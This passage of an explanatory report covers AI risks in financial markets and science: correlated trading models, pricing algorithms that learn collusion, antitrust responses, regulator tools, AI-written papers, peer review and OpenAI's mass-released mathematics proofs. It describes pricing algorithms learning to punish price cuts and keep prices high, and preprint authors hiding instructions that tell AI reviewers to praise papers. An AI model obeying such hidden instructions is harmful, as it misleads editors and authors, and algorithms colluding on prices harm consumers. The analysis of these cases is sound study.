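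Something similar happened to quantitative funds before modern AI. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo argued that one or more large funds had sold their shares in a hurry, which hurt other funds with similar statistical strategies and led some of them to sell too. Each fund's model could have passed an inspection on its own, because the danger came from the overlap between the funds' strategies.

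The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists market correlations among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. But its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, found little evidence that generative AI was trading fully autonomously. Firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. Agents at different firms could still generate similar signals if they ran on the same underlying model, even if a person approved each order.

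In a survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 per cent of financial firms said they used OpenAI's models. These firms would not necessarily make the same trades, because they give the models different data and instructions, and four of their five most common uses were back-office work. Measuring the overlap would require comparing many firms' models or trades, and few authorities have started. Of the 115 authorities that answered the question, six, or 5 per cent, collected data on market correlations driven by AI, and 57 per cent had no plans to do so within two years. The Financial Stability Board had called for better monitoring in November 2024, about a year before the survey, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*.

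### How pricing algorithms learn not to compete

AI can also affect markets slowly, by keeping prices high. Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations each earn €100 a day when both charge a high price and €60 when both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it takes most of the customers and earns €150. An algorithm that maximised only today's profit would always cut. But if the rival responds by charging the low price for the next two days, the station that cut first earns 150 + 60 + 60 = €270 over three days, when it could have earned €300 by keeping its price high. If both stations use algorithms that experiment for long enough, the algorithms can learn this and keep prices high without exchanging messages or having any concept of a cartel.

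Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple algorithms would learn this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *p*) of how much profit it can expect, now and later, from charging price *p* when last period's prices were *s*. After each period it updates the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *p*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

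Here π is the profit the algorithm has just made, *s*′ is the new set of prices, and the maximum is its highest estimate across the prices *p*′ it could charge next. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on future profit. The algorithm usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, which it does less often over time.

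In the main experiment, two algorithms sold competing products, each choosing from 15 prices. Over 1,000 runs, their profits averaged 85 per cent on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 100 per cent is what a monopolist would earn. The average fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the algorithms might have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. So the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The algorithms had learned to punish a price cut, and in most cases the punishment made the cut unprofitable.

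This took around 850,000 periods on average. That is over 2,300 years at one price change a day, and about 19 months at one a minute, during which real costs and customers would change. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their algorithms in simulations before using them. Language models may need less time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models such as GPT-4 set prices, and pairs of them reached prices above the competitive level within runs of 300 periods. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, so a company could raise prices by accident through the way it phrased a prompt.

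Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied the same problem in financial trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulated market, two or more algorithms are given an asset's true value, while other investors trade partly at random and a market maker sets the price. An algorithm that trades heavily on this information pushes the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit every algorithm can make from the information. Colluding therefore means trading less heavily than competing algorithms would.

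The trading algorithms learned to trade less heavily in two ways. When there was little random trading, they could detect from the price when another had traded too much, and they punished it by trading heavily themselves. When there was a lot of random trading, they could not detect this, but they still earned more than they would have under competition. An algorithm that lost money after trading heavily rated that strategy lower and seldom tried it again, even if the loss was bad luck. Because the algorithms learned in the same way, they all acquired this bias, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices became less informative and the market less liquid. A regulator looking only for threats and punishments would miss the effects of the shared bias.

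### The German petrol stations

All of these results come from simulations. The best-known evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, which first appeared in 2020 and in a journal in 2024. German petrol stations have to report every price change to the competition authority, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for abrupt changes in stations' behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

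Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as better management. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from how many of its brand's other stations had, which they used as a measure of decisions at brand headquarters.

In the 2020 version, adoption raised a station's profit margin by about 9 per cent on average, but didn't raise margins at stations without a local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did, starting about a year later. Better demand forecasting is hard to reconcile with this pattern, because it should also have helped a single adopter or a local monopolist. The delay also fits algorithms that needed time to learn. But the study inferred which stations used the software and didn't examine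 its code, so it can't establish whether the algorithms punished price cuts or human managers learned to trust higher recommendations.

The competition authority had every price in real time, which is more than most regulators have, but the margins still rose. A regulator can see from price data that something has changed, but not how an algorithm would respond if a rival cut its price.

### Antitrust law without an agreement

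Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Competitors who only watch and match each other's prices don't break it. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand a company's internal documents. When two algorithms learn separately to keep prices high, there are no emails or secret meetings to suggest one.

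Courts have a good reason to require proof of an agreement: a gas station owner can see a rival's prices across the road, and a judge can't sensibly order her to ignore them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but in 1984 an appeals court overturned its main attempt to use this power against parallel pricing.

The case against RealPage, the best-known American one on pricing software, was easier for the government because the landlords shared a supplier. RealPage's software recommended rents using private data from competing landlords. ProPublica reported on it in October 2022, and the Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024. They argued that landlords who gave RealPage their data, knowing that rivals did the same, had agreed to share sensitive information. On that argument, the landlords resembled a cartel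 whose members talk to a common adviser instead of to each other.

In November 2025, 37 months after the ProPublica article, the Justice Department proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents and would train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. It would also remove features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage didn't admit wrongdoing. The settlement restricts the data the software can use, so RealPage could still comply while using a model that learned from public listings to keep rents high.

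*Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025) shows how much RealPage depended on shared data. Guests sued over pricing software that several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had bought, but on appeal they did not claim that it pooled the hotels' confidential information. A federal appeals court held that buying the same software separately did not restrain trade.

New York and California changed their laws that autumn. New York's law, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that recommends rents by combining several landlords' data. California's AB 325 covers pricing algorithms in any industry that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data, public or private. It bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to follow its recommendations. It also makes cases under the state's antitrust law easier to bring,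 because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

These laws help most where competitors use the same product. They don't prohibit a company from building its own algorithm, even if it learns by itself to avoid price cuts, as in the simulations. California's easier pleading rule might get such a case past its first hearing, but the plaintiff would eventually have to prove an agreement.

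The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a different approach in 2018, in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. The law would ban pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as punishing a rival's price cut, and investigators would look for these properties by feeding an algorithm test data. Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test when they forced a price cut. Investigators can rerun an algorithm a thousand times, which makes it easier to investigate in this respect than a human cartel member. But test results may soon be out of date if a company retrains its algorithm every week, and they depend on how closely the simulated rivals resemble real ones.

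### A withdrawn rule and voluntary guidance

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a new rule for another use of algorithms. Brokers and advisers that used predictive technology with investors would have had to eliminate conflicts of interest that put the firm's interests ahead of investors', or neutralise their effect. For example, a trading app that earns money from each trade could use a model to work out which notifications make its customers trade more. Critics objected that the rule's definition of the technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others.

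Brokers must still act in their retail customers' best interest when they recommend an investment, and advisers have a general duty of loyalty. These duties apply whether or not software is involved. But a notification that nudges someone to trade may not count as a recommendation. The proposal would have covered such notifications, though it would have done little about models that trade alike, since it concerned conflicts between a firm and its customers.

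A binding rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010, after the flash crash, probably matters more for AI agents that place orders. It requires brokers with exchange access to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit limits. The rule didn't stop faulty software at Knight Capital from losing more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls, which didn't require attributing any intent to the software.

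The newest international guidance is voluntary. The FSB's June draft contains 12 practices for financial firms, covering areas such as board responsibilities, data quality, human oversight and outside suppliers. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the draft recommended human approval for high-risk actions by AI agents, such as transactions above a certain size. It also suggested firms could adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

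The FSB published the final version on 15 October, about four months later. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents after comments on the draft and growing interest from firms. The FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also dropped the comparison with employees, warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This correction is sensible, because the program that sold futures in 2010 followed its instructions exactly, while few human traders would have kept selling at any price.

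If an approval trigger applies only to single orders over $1 million, an agent can place 50 orders of $900,000 without permission, so a firm would also have to limit the total. Even good limits at each firm don't prevent a hundred firms from selling at once. The practices cover how firms manage their own models, but market correlations arise between firms, and only an authority that can see the whole market could detect them.

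The FSB's decisions create no legal obligations that a court could strike down, which helps explain how it could finish its sound practices for AI adoption in four months. Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors anyway (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). A bank that ignores its supervisor's expectations can face closer inspections. The practices' effect will depend on which national authorities adopt them. Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not design them to address the risks of frontier models, though some would help firms respond to those risks.

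Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote mainly about those risks in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August. According to the Financial Stability Board's (2026) summary, he is most immediately concerned about AI's effect on cyberattacks. He asked governments to support the safe release of models and told firms to ensure they could recover from an attack. He also warned that borrowing to buy shares, together with high valuations and optimism about AI, could deepen a market fall. Seers reports for Reuters that Bailey said many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

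Bailey's request shows a limit to financial regulators' authority. They can order a bank to strengthen its defences, but they generally can't stop an AI developer from releasing a model that helps criminals attack the bank. They have more power over some of the banks' suppliers. In November 2025 the European Union's financial supervisors put 19 technology companies, including the main American cloud providers, under direct oversight as critical suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, the top three cloud providers served more than 80 per cent of the financial firms, which suggests why this oversight matters.

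### AI agents at firms and at regulators

The Cambridge survey also found that 52 per cent of financial firms were using AI agents, compared with 28 per cent of regulators. The figure for firms includes 29 per cent that were only running pilots and 23 per cent that had moved beyond them.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because participation was voluntary, respondents described their own organisations, and firms keen on AI were probably more likely to answer. Only two of the 130 regulators operated in North America, so the figures are weak evidence about American supervision. The answers date from October 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic's warning about Mythos. A regulator can also supervise a bank that uses AI agents without having its own, just as it can supervise traders without a trading desk. But it needs to know what firms are using, and only 24 per cent of authorities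 collected data on industry AI adoption.

Regulators used AI most for detecting market misconduct. Of the 74 regulators to which this task applied, seven had fully deployed such a tool and 16 were piloting or developing one, a combined 31 per cent. For monitoring risks to the whole financial system, only four of 107 had a tool in full use and 17 had one in development. Use was growing by the end of 2026. In early December, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication.

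A tool that reads traders' messages can help catch people who arrange prices in a chat room, but not pricing algorithms that never send a message. Developers usually train or test misconduct detectors on known offences, such as Sarao's cancelled orders. Past cases offer few examples of algorithms that hold back from competing, because doing so may break no rule.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose that one in 10,000 trading patterns is abusive, and that a tool catches 90 per cent of the abusive ones but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Out of a million patterns, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag almost 10,000, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. A better tool would raise fewer false alarms, but investigators would still have to check its alerts before accusing anyone. Buying more tools without hiring investigators would therefore mostly add to the backlog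 of unchecked alerts. In the survey, 48 per cent of regulators named a lack of AI training as an obstacle and 47 per cent a shortage of talent.

The Cambridge Centre wants regulators to have agents that can monitor and respond to risks at machine speed, according to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*. Monitoring at that speed makes sense, but letting an agent intervene is riskier, since the automatic halts of August 2015 caused trouble even though they followed simple published rules. Traders would find it harder to anticipate an agent's decisions, and some might sell early for fear of a halt. Circuit breakers already stop trading within seconds, so an agent would have to make much better decisions to justify the added uncertainty.

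Better data would probably help more. Since 2018, European rules have required investment firms to name the algorithm responsible for a trade when they report it to regulators. If firms also had to name the model and supplier behind each algorithm, supervisors could check whether users of the same model sold at the same time. Firms could add this to reports they already send, so the change should take far less time than building the American audit trail did. But firms would have to update the information as suppliers replaced their models, and supervisors would have to ask for it before the next crash.

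## Whether science can check work produced with AI

Financial supervisors can order a bank to hand over its records, but nobody has that kind of power over science as a whole. Journals can reject or retract a paper, funders can withhold money, and universities can dismiss staff. Researchers do most of the daily checking by peer reviewing each other's manuscripts, usually without pay. This system relied partly on papers being slow to write, which limited how many needed review. AI has made writing much faster, but in most fields checking has sped up far less.

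### Estimating AI use from vocabulary

Authors rarely say how much they used AI, so researchers infer it from word choice. After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delves" and "underscores" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues measured the change in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They adapted a method epidemiologists use to estimate a pandemic's toll, which compares recorded deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

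Suppose that a share *q* of abstracts would contain at least one telltale word if nobody used AI, and that a share *p* actually do. If authors used AI for a share *f* of abstracts, and a share *a* of those contain a telltale word, then

*p* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*q*

which gives *f* = (*p* − *q*)/(*a* − *q*). The denominator can't exceed 1, so *f* is at least *p* − *q*. If 10 per cent of abstracts would normally contain such words and 25 per cent do, AI helped to write at least 15 per cent of them.

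Kobak and colleagues used changes in word frequency to estimate that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts in 2024 involved AI, or roughly 200,000 papers a year. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) also uses word frequency, but on the full texts of open-access papers, and estimates that 89 per cent involved AI by the end of 2025. Much of the difference arises because the first figure is a lower bound and a full paper has many more paragraphs in which an author could have used AI.

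AI use also varies by field. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) covers 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024 and finds that signs of AI use grew fastest in computer science and were much weaker in mathematics.

These estimates count papers that involve AI, whether or not the papers are bad. Many authors use AI only to correct their English, which probably helps reviewers. And if 89 per cent of papers involve AI, an editor who knows that an author used it has learned almost nothing about whether the paper deserves suspicion.

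### More papers for the same reviewers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), which first appeared in *Science* in December 2025, provides better evidence of a growing burden. It used the text of abstracts to estimate when each scientist began writing with AI, then compared that scientist's later output with that of others. Across 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review), scientists who adopted AI produced 23.7 to 89.3 per cent more manuscripts, depending on their field and background.

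Some of that increase may not be due to AI. A scientist who is about to finish several projects has more reason to try a writing tool, and posting more papers creates more chances to detect AI use. But reviewers would struggle to keep up with even the lowest estimated increase. If each paper needs three reviews and every researcher writes 24 per cent more papers, they each have to write 24 per cent more reviews too.

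Reviewers can also no longer treat complex writing as a sign of good research. Before AI, the two tended to go together, perhaps because complex writing took skill and effort. Among AI-assisted manuscripts, complex writing was more often a sign of weak work. An editor who used to reject badly written papers after a page now has to read further. The same study found one benefit, which is that AI users cite a wider range of earlier work, including books and lesser-known papers.

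Peer reviewers also use AI. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews for several machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, examined about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, one of the largest such conferences, and classified 21 per cent as entirely AI-generated. These figures don't give a growth rate, because the first is a share of text and the second is a share of whole reviews. Pangram's result also depends on the accuracy of its own detector. Still, thousands of authors at that conference probably received a review written entirely by AI.

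### Paper mills and retractions

A paper mill is a business that produces articles and sells places on their author lists. According to the opinion piece *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, mills take data from public databases, run them through a standard analysis and have AI write the introduction and discussion. Suchak and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in research based on an American national health survey. Papers linking a single factor in the survey to a disease averaged about four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. The researchers couldn't establish how many came from mills, but many of the papers had similar faults, such as using only part of the available data without explaining why.

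The best measurement of the gap between fraud and correction is *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025), published in PNAS. They found that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles about every 1.5 years, while the number of retractions doubles about every 3.3 years. Over five years, the ratio of suspected articles to retractions therefore grows by a factor of

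2^(5/1.5) / 2^(5/3.3) ≈ 10.1 / 2.9 ≈ 3.5

At these rates, the ratio doubles every two years and nine months. It grows even if both rates stay the same, unlike the gap between AI capability and the age of a law's assumptions.

Journals often take years to retract a paper, but a steady delay can't explain the difference in growth rates. If journals retracted every fraudulent paper three years after publication, there would be a quarter as many retractions as new fraudulent papers, but retractions would double just as often. Retractions are growing more slowly because journals are retracting a shrinking share of fraudulent papers, or because investigators have become better at spotting suspicious ones. The comparison is also imperfect because journals retract papers for honest mistakes and other kinds of misconduct.

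Mills were growing quickly before ChatGPT because universities and hospitals reward people for publishing, so the study isn't only about AI. AI may have made them grow faster since. *Confronting the inevitable* (Singer, 2025), a letter responding to the study, argues that the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. It also points out that computers helped expose the problem by finding implausible ties between authors and editors.

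### Limits on applications, preprints and reviews

Some scientific bodies responded to AI quickly. In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, the machine-learning conference ICML announced a ban on papers containing AI-generated text, except as part of an experiment. That June the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications. Neither needed a legislature's permission. But such rules were hard to enforce, because organisers and officials can't easily tell whether a scientist working at home has used a chatbot.

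Later rules relied less on detecting AI. In July 2025 the NIH limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit took effect on 25 September. The NIH also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written. The cap is much easier to enforce than the ban, because officials only have to count applications. It stops extreme cases, but it can't reduce the total much, since few researchers had been submitting more than six. American research funding was in turmoil in 2025, so a change in the number of applications would be weak evidence of the cap's effect.

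On 31 October 2025 arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, announced that it would generally accept review articles and position papers in that field only after peer review. Review articles summarise other people's research, so AI can write a passable one without any new results, and arXiv was receiving hundreds a month. arXiv announced the rule 35 months after ChatGPT's release. The rule shifts some work from arXiv's volunteer moderators to journals and conferences, which also have too much to read. It could also delay a useful warning about a new danger, because researchers often publish such warnings as position papers.

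Authors soon found a way to exploit AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints contained hidden instructions, such as white text on a white background, telling AI systems to give a positive review. Some authors said they had wanted to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules, but an instruction to praise the paper is poorly suited to that purpose. Within weeks, ICML said that hidden instructions meant to obtain a favourable review were misconduct.

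The next year ICML used hidden instructions itself. It let some reviewers use AI and required others to work without it. The organisers then inserted invisible text into the manuscripts, instructing any AI system to include particular phrases in its review. In March 2026 they announced that 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, contained the phrases even though the reviewers had agreed not to use AI. They rejected almost 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

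This is better evidence than a detector's result, because a person is very unlikely to write the chosen phrases by chance. The offenders also lost something they wanted. But the trick caught only reviewers who gave the whole file to a model and copied the answer without noticing the odd phrases, and it works less well once everyone knows about it. The 1 per cent is therefore a minimum, and it covers only reviewers who had promised not to use AI.

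### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An unreleased model had produced them while working on about 4,000 open problems. The manuscripts report significant progress on 372 problems or groups of related problems, about 9 per cent of those the model tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

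OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also corrected proofs, hypotheses and citations in 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs like these are normal at the frontier of mathematics.

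Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). Finding those errors will take experts a lot of time, as many of the papers are over 100 pages long. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its author tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

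### What a Lean proof settles

Many of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, roughly a specification, and a proof as a program that meets it. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone writes a program that takes any two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, and shows that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). A small core program then checks that each step follows from the rules. If it accepts the proof, readers don't have to trust the person or the AI that wrote it.

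Human referees can't always confirm that a proof is correct. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes the case of Thomas Hales, who in 1998 announced a proof of a centuries-old conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. After years of review, the referees couldn't certify the whole proof. Hales and a large team finished a computer-checked version in 2014.

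But Lean checks only the statement it receives. Suppose a programmer translating a theorem accidentally adds a condition that no number satisfies, such as being both even and odd. Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about such numbers, because there are none to contradict it. Someone who understands the original problem therefore has to read the formal statement and all the definitions it uses, and make sure the code doesn't assume what it is supposed to prove. This is far less work than checking a 100-page proof, but it still takes a specialist.

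The Lean proof may also differ from the paper. In September OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the paper's argument (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result is probably correct, but a mathematician who wants to understand it may study an argument that Lean never checked.

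Lean also can't check whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. Scientific American reports that the key step in an earlier result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which the company's announcement didn't appear to acknowledge. Lean can't check whether a result matters, either. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

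### How much of the release people have verified

Reports of how many results came with Lean proofs differ partly because some count manuscripts and others count problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) says OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42 per cent. Hindustan Times counts 127 of the 372 problems, or 34 per cent. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives only 162 manuscripts, a figure that neither way of counting explains. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew had no Lean proofs.

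Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs, but it is unclear how far independent verification has progressed since then. At the end of November, Infobae still gave a figure of about 42 per cent, in an article that relied mostly on reporting from October.

If a specialist needed a month to check each of the 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof, one person would need about 35 years to check them all. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost OpenAI between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Even if both estimates are wrong by a factor of five, checking the results by hand costs far more than producing them.

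Machine checking is getting faster, though. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in early September Anthropic used a swarm of AI agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. By 9 November the company said it could do the same job in 30 hours, about nine times as fast. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. A 2013 proof about sums of three primes, which had grown to more than 500 pages, was formally checked in November 2026.

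These examples are strong evidence that AI can reduce the backlog of unchecked proofs in mathematics, but they don't guarantee that every translation is reliable. A paper from Meta in May claimed to formalise 26 textbooks but contained many errors, according to Quanta Magazine. Experts examined the Anthropic and Axiom work and were satisfied, but they can't give the same attention to hundreds of new results a month.

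### Who sets the terms for publishing AI mathematics

OpenAI didn't need a grant or a journal's approval to publish its results, so the usual penalties in science had little effect. Mathematicians could only give advice, refuse to cooperate or criticise the company in public. An advisory group of nine mathematicians, formed after the Navier–Stokes announcement, had urged AI companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). OpenAI said it drew on this advice, but it didn't name the model, and Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. OpenAI also didn't publish the roughly 3,600 problems on which it reported no significant progress, though Sutherland says it should.

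OpenAI changed its approach within three weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that when the company announced more results in late October, it asked outside experts to explain some of them and to make sure they credited earlier researchers. It gave a 1,147-page proof in theoretical physics to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. This protects other researchers from many unchecked claims, but until then they can't check the proof of a result that OpenAI has already announced.

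### Can AI reviewers restore the balance?

In other sciences, AI reviewers would have to do much of the checking that Lean does in mathematics. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment so far. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on randomly chosen reviews, pointing out vague criticism, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27 per cent revised their reviews. Researchers who compared the old and new versions without knowing which was which generally preferred the new ones. The feedback made reviews more useful to authors, but it had no significant effect on which papers the conference accepted, so the experiment provides little evidence that the conference chose better papers.

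In a larger trial that gave AI a more direct role, the AAAI conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting. The system wrote them all in less than a day. In a survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on technical accuracy and suggestions for research. AI can produce reviews as fast as other AI systems produce papers. But the survey measured opinions of the reviews, and an author can rate a review highly even if it misses a fatal error.

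Extra AI reviews may also catch fewer additional errors than expected. If two people each miss a certain error 40 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 16 per cent of the time. But if two copies of one model tend to miss the same errors, the second review adds little. Errors are more likely to go unnoticed when a similar model helped write the paper. Researchers can also run a manuscript through a reviewing tool until it produces no more criticism, which improves honest papers but also lets dishonest researchers learn how to pass review.

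In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI described its attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". It first thought one of the proofs was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

A conference could test AI reviewers more rigorously by planting known errors in some manuscripts, with the authors' permission, and comparing how many errors people find with and without AI. Even a very good result would apply only to errors that can be detected by reading, and a paper about a new drug may be consistent even though nobody ran the experiment. Journals can already require raw data and code for publication, and AI could rerun the analysis for every submission. That would catch careless work and make fraud harder, but a paper mill can fabricate data as well as text. For suspicious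 papers, someone would still have to contact the laboratory or repeat the experiment.
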